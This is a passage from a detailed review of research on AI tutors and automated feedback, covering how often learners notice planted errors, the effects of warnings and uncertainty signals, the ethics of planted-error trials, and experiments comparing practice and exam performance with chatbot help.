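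Research on erroneous examples, which are wrong solutions given to students to study and correct, offers some support for the idea. The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* describes a study in which Deanne Adams and colleagues used such examples to teach decimals. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* found the same combination of discomfort and learning as the 2025 trial. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) connect the trial to this research and conclude that errors are not harmful in themselves and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them.

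The benefit is not consistent, though. In *Refuting Misconceptions*, Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues had 75 undergraduates practise fractions with a computer tutor, with or without erroneous examples, and found no significant difference between the two groups' gains. More importantly, a student correcting an erroneous example knows that it is wrong, whereas a faulty hint comes from a source that is supposed to help, so the learner has to discover the error before benefiting from it.

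One of the trial's results also casts some doubt on the idea that spotting errors produced the learning. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at spotting wrong feedback, so they should have gained more from it, but prior knowledge made no detectable difference to the gains. A trial usually needs several times as many people to detect such an interaction as to detect a simple difference between groups, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but leaves it without direct support. The extra time alone might have produced the gains. A group given correct feedback and a prompt to spend longer on each problem would help to separate the two explanations.

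The post-test repeated the pre-test questions exactly, which may also have contributed to the gains. Memory of the questions alone can't explain why two groups beat the group without feedback, since everyone saw the same questions twice. But a learner who became suspicious and worked longer had more time to go back over those questions, and would then score higher without being able to solve new ones. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the Illinois experiment by changing each question slightly for the post-test, so that a remembered answer would be wrong. Repeated questions may also fail to detect harm, because a false rule learned from a faulty hint would show only on questions where the rule gives a wrong answer.

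Participants' prior knowledge also matters. In Pardos and Bhandari's experiment, the adults who practised elementary algebra without hints improved from 61% to 84%. They had finished high school, most were probably over 35, and a little practice was presumably enough to bring back what they had once known. Such adults can recognise and repair a faulty step, but a 12-year-old new to equations has much less knowledge to check the feedback against. In their abstract, Steinbach and colleagues describe their participants only as "learners", so it is unclear which of these groups they resemble.

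Perhaps the most important detail is whether learners could see the correct answer, which all of them could ask for in the earlier experiment. Suppose the answer is *x* = 4 and the hint reaches *x* = 7. A learner who can see the correct answer knows that the hint is faulty and can look for the bad step, much as in an erroneous-example lesson. Otherwise, the learner may adopt the faulty method. It is unclear from the abstract which situation applied, and the trial's result would mean something quite different in each.

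If the answer was available, learners may also have learned much of the material from it. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment with learners who had little prior knowledge, found no evidence that adding a personalised explanation to a generic one improved learning. The researchers suggest that novices may not be able to understand elaborate explanations. If learners gain little from correct explanations, errors in them should do little harm. This can be only part of the reason, because explanations do help on average. *The Future of Feedback* (Meyer, Köller and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of 50 researchers, cites several meta-analyses in which feedback with explanations, hints or worked examples was more effective than feedback that gave only the result or the correct answer.

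An evaluator could settle most of these questions with one more trial. They would recruit students new to the topic, show half of them the correct answer, and then test everyone on new questions, preferably some weeks later. Until someone runs that trial, the 2025 result is best treated as evidence that wrong feedback does not always prevent learning, but not as a reason to tolerate wrong feedback.

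### How noticeable an error is

The trial's main lesson is that evaluators can't predict harm from an error rate unless they also know how noticeable the errors are. An accuracy figure counts a hint with the wrong answer the same as a hint with the right answer and a false reason. The wrong answer is easy to catch if the right one is on the screen, but the false reason is much harder to catch.

Let *E* be the number of wrong hints, *n* the share of them that learners notice, *u* the learning lost after an unnoticed error and *k* the learning lost after a noticed one. Then

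expected loss = *E* × [(1 − *n*) × *u* + *n* × *k*].

If noticing an error teaches the learner something, *k* is negative. Suppose two tutors each give 100 hints, and learners notice 90% of the first tutor's 20 errors and 20% of the second tutor's five. Suppose also that each unnoticed error leads to 0.2 fewer right answers on a later test, about the same loss as from a false acceptance in the Illinois survey.

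| | First tutor | Second tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hints | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong hints that learners do not notice | 2 | 4 |
| Right answers lost if a noticed error costs nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Right answers lost if a noticed error costs 0.05 | 1.3 | 0.85 |

The second tutor makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but does twice the damage if noticed errors are harmless. If each noticed error reduces the number of right answers by even 0.05, the second tutor does less damage. The evaluator therefore has to measure how often learners notice errors and what happens after both noticed and unnoticed ones. Noticed errors also do other harm, since learners in the always-wrong group were more confused and took longer, and students outside an experiment might stop using the tutor.

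To measure *n*, an evaluator can show learners a known mixture of right and wrong hints and ask them to mark the ones they think are wrong. The right hints are necessary because some learners doubt every hint. A learner who marks 80% of the wrong hints and 70% of the right ones is barely distinguishing between them. The trial's abstract gives an average accuracy rating for each group. These averages show that learners who saw more errors trusted the feedback less, but they can't show whether learners in the half-wrong group could tell which hints were wrong.

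Evaluators should not assume that strong students will catch the errors. According to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*, students with a background in the Physics Olympiad rated wrong physics feedback almost as highly as right feedback. Learners in a later chatbot experiment missed most of its planted errors. In the 2025 trial, one group received wrong feedback on every problem, which probably made the errors unusually easy to suspect. Learners have little reason to check a tutor that is right 19 times out of 20.

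Better models may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. Majority voting removes a model's erratic mistakes but keeps its consistent ones, which are more likely to look plausible. If that is right, halving the error rate will reduce the harm by less than half. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an evaluator could do so with little effort by having learners judge samples of wrong hints from before and after an improvement.

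### Ratings of usefulness

Steinbach and colleagues contradict themselves about how useful learners found the feedback. In one sentence of the abstract, they write that the always-wrong group rated it more useful than the other two groups did. Near the end, they write that perceived usefulness, unlike the learning gain, declined as errors increased. The second statement fits better with the lower accuracy ratings and with their conclusion that researchers should rely on experiments more than on subjective impressions. The first may be a slip, with "more" written instead of "less", but this is a guess.

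On either reading, learners rated two kinds of feedback differently even though both had produced gains, so usefulness ratings were a poor guide to learning. The direction of the difference still matters to a developer. If ratings fall as errors increase, low ratings can at least alert the developer to an inaccurate system, though they may understate how much students learn from it. If ratings rise with errors, a developer who picks the version that students rate highest could choose the least accurate one.

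Meyer and colleagues note a lack of evidence that students' perceptions of feedback predict their engagement or learning. They add that students may judge feedback by the credibility of its source rather than by its quality. A developer can change how credible a tutor seems by altering its name or tone, without making its hints more accurate.

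## A chatbot with planted errors and attempts to help learners notice them

The harm from a wrong hint depends on whether the learner notices it, but good automated tutors make so few errors that evaluators can rarely observe this. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that human tutors in a trial in British classrooms found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model. At that rate, an evaluator would have to read about 72,000 messages to collect 100 errors. At the 7% error rate in Munich, the evaluator would still have to read about 1,400 comments. The errors that Herklotz and colleagues found there ranged from small technical slips to misleading explanations, so 100 of them would include only a few of some kinds.

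A quicker way is to plant errors. The evaluator prepares wrong replies in advance, shows them to learners at known points, and compares those learners with others who receive correct replies. Some of the researchers behind the Illinois short-answer experiment then did this with a chatbot.

### The statistics chatbot

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that teaches introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. A press release from Li's university, *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), describes the set-up. The 177 participants were college students and adult learners who worked through practice problems on a site resembling the online course platform Coursera. They could ask the chatbot for help at any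 time, consult an online textbook or search the internet. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

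The gap of about 35 percentage points is larger than the loss from either kind of marking error in the Illinois short-answer experiment, but the Illinois loss was measured on a post-test taken without help. Here, learners solved the practice problems with the wrong reply in front of them, so some of the gap comes from copying. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and self-efficacy (learners' belief that they can master the material).

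The number of reports probably understates how many learners resisted the errors. For every 100 errors, each concerning one practice problem, learners report about 15 and answer 25 to 30 of the problems correctly. In at least 10 cases, then, a learner answers correctly without reporting the error. Some of these learners may have noticed the error but not bothered to report it, as 17 of the 36 online participants in the Illinois experiment admitted doing. Others may have ignored the chatbot's reply and relied on what they knew.

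Learners also don't always treat a mistake as a reason for caution. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), programming students who noticed a tutor's mistake usually explained it away or played it down. One student's AI tutor had accepted a wrong explanation of some code. The student, who discovered this only when the tutor showed model answers, called the mistake "expected".

A larger bonus might have produced more reports, but probably not enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people answered questions with advice from a model that was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved without AI.

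Li and colleagues call their study a quasi-experiment and used Bayesian methods to adjust for differences between learners, as in the short-answer experiment. Some adjustment was necessary because learners chose when to ask for help. People who ask about a topic probably understand it less well than people who don't, and would do worse on its problems even with a perfect chatbot. This may explain part of the gap, though hardly most of it.

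### Why checking failed

Learners could have found the errors with the textbook or a quick search, but they had to suspect a reply before they would check it. Many checked only if the reply conflicted with what they already believed. This works for experts, but beginners have few beliefs for an error to conflict with, and some of those may be wrong in the same way as the chatbot. Other learners assumed the chatbot knew better, especially on a new topic, because it wrote fluently and confidently.

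Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors. However, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that higher trust was associated with better answers when the chatbot was right and worse answers when it was wrong. Evaluators therefore should not necessarily try to lower trust in general.

People with little chatbot experience and non-native speakers of English were less likely to report errors, but practice accuracy fell furthest among women and people with little prior knowledge of statistics. An evaluator who counted only error reports would have missed which groups' accuracy fell most. The press release does not explain why accuracy fell further among women than among men.

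The result for prior knowledge seems to contradict the Illinois experiment, but the errors were of different kinds. In Illinois, stronger students lost more points to false acceptances than weaker ones did, at least among those who took part online. A false acceptance hides a flaw in the student's own answer, and strong students are more ready to believe that their answer is good. People who already know the material have fewer gaps in their knowledge for a chatbot's false statement to fill.

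Li suggests that students use such chatbots later in their learning, for example before a test, rather than when they first meet a concept. This fits the result for prior knowledge, although the study did not vary when learners got the chatbot. Following the advice would withhold help when students most need it, so it makes more sense for a chatbot that errs often than for one that errs as rarely as LearnLM.

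### Asking students to judge every answer

Students can do much better than 15% when asked to look for errors. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, but also 21% of the right ones.

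Being asked about each solution probably explains some of the difference, but these students had also taken or were taking a course in the subject, and half of the solutions they saw were wrong. Nobody asks a student at home about each chatbot reply, so the 15% is likely closer to ordinary use. Students who used AI more often tended to be worse at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36), although four judgements per student are a rough measure.

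The detection rate also depends on the kind of error planted. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly described invented citations and false facts. The researchers suspect that this reflects which errors students can detect more than which errors chatbots make, since anyone can look up a citation, but finding a flaw in reasoning requires knowledge of the subject. Planting only invented citations would therefore overstate how well learners notice errors in general. It is better to plant several kinds of error and report a detection rate for each.

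### Shorter answers and constant uncertainty

If learners overlook errors because replies are long and confident, a developer can make the replies shorter or less confident. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried both in another quasi-experiment, reported in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

The less wordy chatbot helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. Both results make sense, because learners can see that a conclusion doesn't follow if the steps are close together, but a shorter answer doesn't make a false fact look less plausible, and finding one usually requires another source.

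The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the uncertainty signal more credible and keep learners engaged with the material even when they stop using the chatbot. Learners who reject a wrong answer avoid a false belief, but they still need to find the correct answer.

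Constant uncertainty has a basic weakness, which a little probability makes clear. Let *e* be the share of replies that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong replies that carry a warning, and *f* the share of right replies that carry one. Then

P(wrong, given a warning) = *e* × *h* / [*e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

If every reply carries the warning, *h* and *f* are both 1 and the formula reduces to *e*, so the warning doesn't help the learner decide which replies to check. Suppose instead that 10% of replies are wrong, and that the warning appears on 80% of the wrong replies and 20% of the right ones. A reply with a warning then has a 31% chance of being wrong, and a reply without one has a chance of less than 3%. A learner who checked only the marked replies, about a quarter of them all, could find 80% of the errors. An evaluator would have to measure *h* and *f* for the specific chatbot before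 relying on such a signal.

Even an informative signal can have unexpected effects on behaviour. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a language model's uncertainty to people using it to make decisions. When the display marked individual words or word fragments, people agreed with the model more often. When it marked the relations stated in a reply, they searched the internet less and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking. A developer who adds confidence marks should therefore test whether students still open the textbook.

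### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

Most chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested such a notice in autumn 2025 with 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. The researchers had written the rules behind the hints by hand, and the hints contained no errors.

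In each of seven classes, twelve randomly chosen pupils saw a pop-up saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a pop-up asking them to read Maddox's messages carefully. Each pop-up appeared three times. Giving both groups a pop-up was a good choice because any difference between them then comes from the mention of mistakes, not from the interruption.

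| | Warned of mistakes | Told to read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Hints requested per step | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Errors per step | 0.49 | 0.46 |

Pupils who saw the warning asked for 45% more hints (p = 0.02). Their error rate and time per step did not differ significantly from the other group's. A standard correction for testing three outcomes would require a p-value below 0.017, so the result for hints is suggestive but not firm.

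The increase in hint requests is also hard to interpret, because someone who doubts a tutor might be expected to ask it for less help. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that pupils wanted further hints to clarify the ones they doubted, or that the warning made them less sure of their own work. They also acknowledge that frequent requests can be a misuse of help, as when a pupil clicks through hints to reach the answer.

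The chatbot made no errors, so the experiment could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch them, and any doubt the warning caused was misplaced. The pupils took a pre-test, but class cancellations kept many from taking the post-test, so the paper gives no learning results. The researchers propose repeating the study with real errors. That would be worthwhile because Shabrina and colleagues recommended telling students that feedback can be wrong, and many products already do so.

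### Telling students how accurate a grader is

A general warning gives students no idea of how often a system is wrong. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, the researchers gave much more detail to a randomly chosen 81 of the 155 students in an introductory programming course. All the students explained code in plain English and got written feedback from a GPT-4 grader. The 81 first read a statement that the grader was about as accurate as human graders and judged overall meaning rather than looking for keywords, and they took a short quiz on it. For each question, they then saw how accurate the grader had been and how many earlier answers the researchers had tested it on.

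These students rated the accuracy of the grading at 0.90 on average on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the other students (p = 0.03). They were no more willing than the other students to have the grader mark their exams (0.78 against 0.84), and scores on a test before and after the activity did not differ significantly between the groups. The accuracy rating was one of nine survey items, so a single p-value of 0.03 could well have arisen by chance.

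Even if the effect is real, it shows that students thought better of the grader, not that they judged it more accurately. The scale runs from disagreement to agreement, so we can't tell which point on it matches a grader that is right 85% of the time. Hsu and colleagues asked students who used an earlier Illinois grader for percentages, so they could show that students overestimated false rejections almost fivefold.

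The accuracy figures were uncertain. The researchers aimed for at least 80% accuracy on at least 20 student answers per question. If a grader gets 16 of 20 answers right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%. Students who see "80%" should also see that range, or the developer should test the grader on more answers.

The statement also covered only false rejections. It included advice to reword an answer if the grader marked it wrong, because the grader was occasionally mistaken, but no similar advice about answers marked right, although false acceptances are the errors students are least likely to suspect. Rewording can produce more false acceptances, as extra attempts did on the Illinois exam in 2019. A better statement would include both error rates and instructions to compare accepted answers with the model answer. The study did not measure whether students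 caught any of the grader's errors.

### Lessons about AI before the task

Teachers can also prepare students before they use a system. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. The students were given eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half the solutions were wrong. For these, the researchers chose puzzles that GPT-4o had actually answered wrongly but convincingly. Before starting, 19 students read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, while the other 17 read only a general introduction.

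| | General introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Difference | 25 points | 14 points |

The small rise in the first row could easily be chance, but the rise in the second was significant (p = 0.025). The last row measures how well students distinguished wrong solutions from right ones, and it fell. The text seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, though the sample was small.

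How much harm suspicion does depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 replies, of which 7% are wrong, and the text has the same effect as in the puzzle study. Students would reject about five more of the 70 wrong replies and about 165 more of the 930 right ones. They would probably be less suspicious of a tutor that is mostly right than of one that gets four solutions in eight wrong, but the imbalance is large enough to matter.

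Students already reject good advice in ordinary use. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 46 cases, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered incorrectly, and in 13 they followed an incorrect one. ChatGPT presumably gave more good advice than bad, so an evaluator would need rates rather than counts, as in the puzzle study, to tell whether students were better at resisting bad advice than at using good advice.

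The puzzle study also shows how little a student may gain from rejecting a wrong answer. In 69 cases, students rejected a wrong solution from ChatGPT and then chose from the four remaining options. They chose correctly in 22 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Telling people to be sceptical seems no more effective. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, summarises a 2025 study by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI system. The researchers made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Telling participants to question every piece of advice hardly changed how they used the advice and, if anything, tended to make their performance worse. Participants noticed the decline without the instruction, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved. If a tutor makes several errors in its first week, learners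 may therefore still trust it less long after the developer has fixed it.

Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils discussed faulty replies from language models, then predicted whether a given prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and improved it. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but secretly left important details out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot's answers would probably be vague or incomplete.

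When pupils accepted one of these poor prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who had not. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They did not reject good prompts significantly more often, so they showed no clear sign of the indiscriminate doubt that Puppart and Aru found.

Pupils who attended the workshop averaged 11.4 out of 20 on their final answers, and those who didn't averaged 10.3. Both groups wrote those answers with the chatbot's help, so the scores measure how well they used it, not what they learned. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the 76 pupils who attended may have been better at science than the other 40.

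### Outcomes measured for each remedy

Attempts to help students notice a chatbot's errors can help them catch real errors, make them doubt correct feedback, or change what they learn, and a good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another.

| Remedy | Catching real errors | Doubting correct feedback | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | Better for errors of logic | Not among the main results | Not among the main results |
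| Uncertainty in every reply | Fewer wrong answers adopted | Some learners stopped using the chatbot | Mixed |
| Warning that the tutor can make mistakes | Impossible to measure, as there were no errors | Not measured directly; more hint requests | No results, as many pupils missed the post-test |
| Statement of a grader's accuracy | Not measured | Not measured; students rated the grader more accurate | No significant difference |
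| Text about ChatGPT | No significant change | Increased | Not measured |
| Two-hour workshop | More follow-up questions after poor prompts | No clear increase for good prompts | Not measured |

An evaluator can use one trial to measure how often learners doubt wrong replies, how often they doubt right ones, and how much they learn. All learners receive the same mixture of right and wrong replies and can mark any reply as doubtful, but only half get the intervention meant to help them notice errors. They all then take a post-test without help, which measures learning. Far fewer than half the replies should be wrong, since learners become suspicious when every second reply is wrong.

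### Planting errors ethically

Li's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, recommends assessing the impact of such systems before deployment. A planted-error test does this by deliberately misinforming some learners. The best justification is that students would otherwise meet similar errors in ordinary use, where nobody records or corrects the harm. This justification holds only if the planted errors resemble those of the real system. Puppart and Aru used mistakes that a model had made, as did Deutsch and Oca, and this is better than inventing worse ones.

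Consent is awkward because people who know about the errors will look for them. Puppart and Aru obtained approval from an ethics committee, told participants the study was about motivation, and explained its real purpose at the end. An evaluator can often avoid a cover story. If the finished product will warn users that it can make mistakes, the consent form can include the same warning. Participants then know, as later users will, that errors are possible but not where they are. Clerc and colleagues, whose participants were children, obtained consent from the parents and agreement from the pupils.

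The evaluator also has to correct the content, as the Illinois researchers did with human grades, because explaining the purpose does not undo a false belief. Each learner should see the chatbot's wrong replies again, with each mistake pointed out and the right explanation beside it. This should include the errors the learner reported, because a learner can sense that a reply is wrong without knowing the right answer. The evaluator can then ask a few more questions to check whether the correction worked, and offer further help to anyone who still answers incorrectly.

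Evaluators have to wait until after the post-test to correct the planted errors, or the test will measure the effect of the correction. The post-test should therefore come in the same session, so that learners don't go home believing something false. This means evaluators can measure the immediate loss of learning but cannot ethically wait a month to see whether it lasts.

The stakes should be low. Planted errors should not affect grades, payment or course credit, or concern material that students will soon face in an exam. Clerc and colleagues left their science task ungraded. They also used weak suggested prompts instead of false replies, so pupils could get a better answer by asking a better question. This gentler method suits testing whether students question a poor answer, but not measuring the harm from a specific false statement.

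The evaluator should also choose the wrong replies at random, so that the errors are spread fairly across learners. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes software that planted errors in chatbots that children had configured, to teach them about unreliable output. A second model rated each child's settings, and if any rating was low, the software rewrote the reply to be fluent but wrong. This may work as a lesson in writing clear instructions. In an evaluation, however, it would give the most misinformation to the children who were already struggling, and it would make it hard to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of being a weaker student.

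Finally, evaluators should plant no more errors than they need to answer their question. To estimate a detection rate of about 15% to within five percentage points, they need roughly 200 encounters with an error. These could come from 200 learners who meet one error each or 50 who meet four each. Using 50 learners would make the estimate less precise, because one person's responses tend to resemble each other, and would give each learner more to unlearn.

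## Trials that measured learning and motivation

Correct feedback does not always lead to learning. Psychologists distinguish performance, which a teacher can see during practice, from learning, which is a lasting change. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on this distinction, concludes that performance is often an unreliable sign of learning. Trials with a post-test show how much the two can differ.

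### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only notes and a textbook. A second used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was also given the correct solution and common mistakes for each problem, and instructions to give hints and not the answer.

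| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot rows add the estimated effects to the first group's average. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the first group, but exam scores were 17% lower with GPT Base and about the same with GPT Tutor. The 17% is relative to a low average, and the absolute difference was 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 1 to 10 points).

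The estimate for GPT Tutor is more precise, with an interval from about −3 to +2 points, so a substantial benefit is unlikely even though practice scores more than doubled. Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although the trial found no clear improvement.

### Wrong answers and reliance on answers

GPT Base also gave the right answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Its reasoning was faulty in 42% of replies, and its arithmetic was wrong in 8%. The students' lower exam scores could therefore have come from wrong answers or from relying on the chatbot instead of thinking.

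To separate the two, the researchers estimated how the effect of GPT Base on each exam problem changed with its error rate on the matching practice problem. In percentage points, their result was

effect on exam score = −3.5 − 2.9 × *L* − 9.9 × *A*,

where *L* is the share of replies with faulty reasoning and *A* is the share with arithmetic slips. At the average error rates, this gives −3.5 − 1.2 − 0.8 = −5.5 points, almost exactly the measured loss. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the loss would have occurred even if GPT Base had always been right.

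The researchers conclude that reliance was the main cause, but this calculation only weakly supports that conclusion. None of the three numbers differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The same regression also links GPT Base's error rates to the exam scores of students who used GPT Tutor, even though they never saw those errors, so the problems that GPT-4 got wrong must have differed from the others in other ways too.

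Students' behaviour during practice is better evidence, and it suggests that those with GPT Base copied its answers. They mostly asked for the answer. The tool's arithmetic errors also lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch. Students had a reason to copy because practice scores counted towards final grades.

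Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them. The trial can't show which of these two differences prevented the loss. Testing a chatbot that always gave the right answer on request would have helped to separate their effects.

### An assistant that always had the right answer

Liu, Christian and colleagues tested a GPT-5 chatbot in three randomised experiments with American adults (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). They gave the chatbot the solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct solution. After 5 to 12 problems, they removed the chatbot without warning, and participants tried three more problems alone. The control group worked without AI throughout.

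| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and people with an AI assistant could easily reach three by asking it for answers. As a result, they excluded 43 people from the control group but only six from the AI group. The second experiment used a pre-test to decide whom to exclude, and the gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points. That is still 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.019), about the same as the loss in Turkey, even though the assistant in this experiment gave no wrong answers.

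In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had mainly asked for hints or clarification. The groups had scored similarly on the pre-test, but because people chose how to use the assistant, the gap may partly reflect other differences between them.

These adults had learned fractions years earlier and took the final test immediately, so the results are weak evidence about lasting learning. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a much longer study, had similar results. It followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, while their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. The study did not assign AI use at random, so something else may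 have changed at the same time. The full loss on entrance exams appeared only after about two years, so a one-term trial would have missed most of it.

### Explaining an error or helping the student correct it

If answers on demand do harm and hints make little difference, feedback may need to make students do more of the work themselves. Asher, Cao and Carvalho's *Turning Errors into Successes* tested this in a November 2026 experiment in which 400 American adults practised turning descriptions of fences into equations. All of them had failed a screening question on the topic. In one problem, 500 feet of fencing encloses a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, and the answer is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

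The researchers randomly assigned participants to four kinds of feedback. The first group saw only the correct equation. The second also saw a prepared explanation and a diagram. The third saw the same material as the second and, after an error, two or three sentences about that error written by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth group had a Socratic tutor, run by the same model, which asked leading questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

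One participant who used the tutor first wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, then how the gate would change it, and then whether the gate took up the whole side. The participant then wrote the correct equation. Participants in this group corrected 131 of their 206 errors in this way.

| | Correct answer | Prepared explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutor |
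|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on practised skills | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Practice time, in minutes | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Interest in the session (1–6) | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 4.65 |
| Perceived cost (1–6) | 2.71 | 2.98 | 2.85 | 2.40 |
| Frustration (1–6) | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |

The group that received personalised explanations scored 6 points lower than the group that received only the prepared explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Explanations did not reliably raise scores, but participants rated feedback with explanations as clearly more helpful than the correct answer alone (by 0.45 standard deviations).

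Participants who used the Socratic tutor scored 9 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on the practised skills than the average of the two explanation groups (p = 0.048). They did no better on a related skill they had not practised, or on a harder question that combined several skills. A single p-value of 0.048 among three test outcomes is weak evidence, and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The advantage over the prepared explanation alone, which is what most existing software offers, was only 6 points, and with groups of 100 that difference could well be chance.

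The evidence on motivation is stronger. Interest was 0.38 standard deviations higher than in the explanation groups, perceived cost was 0.38 lower and frustration was 0.39 lower (p = 0.002 for each).

### Whether extra time could explain the gain

Participants who used the Socratic tutor spent about six minutes longer than the other groups. In that time, the other groups could have done two or three more problems, nearly doubling their practice. The researchers acknowledge that this extra practice might have helped as much as the tutor did.

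The data don't show whether extra practice time explains the tutor's benefit. Across all participants, those who took longer scored slightly lower on the practised skills (a correlation of −0.13). But people who struggle take longer, so the correlation doesn't rule out that six extra minutes would help a given participant. The tutor's benefit was limited to the practised skills, a pattern that extra practice on those skills could also produce.

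Trials that hold time constant are more useful here. In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), calculus students practised for 60 minutes. Those who explained their reasoning in their own words, with support from a language model, completed an average of 16.9 problems, compared with 58.9 in the control group. Both groups' test scores rose by about 9%, so the explainers learned as much from far fewer problems, but no more per hour. They also gave better explanations on one type of new problem.

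*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which over 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee used a mathematics program called NUMI for one class period. After a mistake, half of them could work through the problem with an AI tutor, while the others saw a worked solution. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer the next question correctly after a mistake, but they completed fewer questions. A week later, 40.2% of them correctly answered a question on the first skill they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without the tutor (p = 0.065). Among students who could move on freely, the tutor made almost no difference.

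In both studies, when total time was the same, help that took longer per problem produced little or no extra learning. Part or all of the 9-point gain in the fence experiment could therefore be due to the extra time learners spent. Extra time is much less likely to explain the lower frustration, since a longer session would normally be more tiring. The tutor's friendly tone may have helped reduce frustration. The researchers had instructed it to be encouraging, and the other groups had no conversation.

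### Hints and test cases in a programming course

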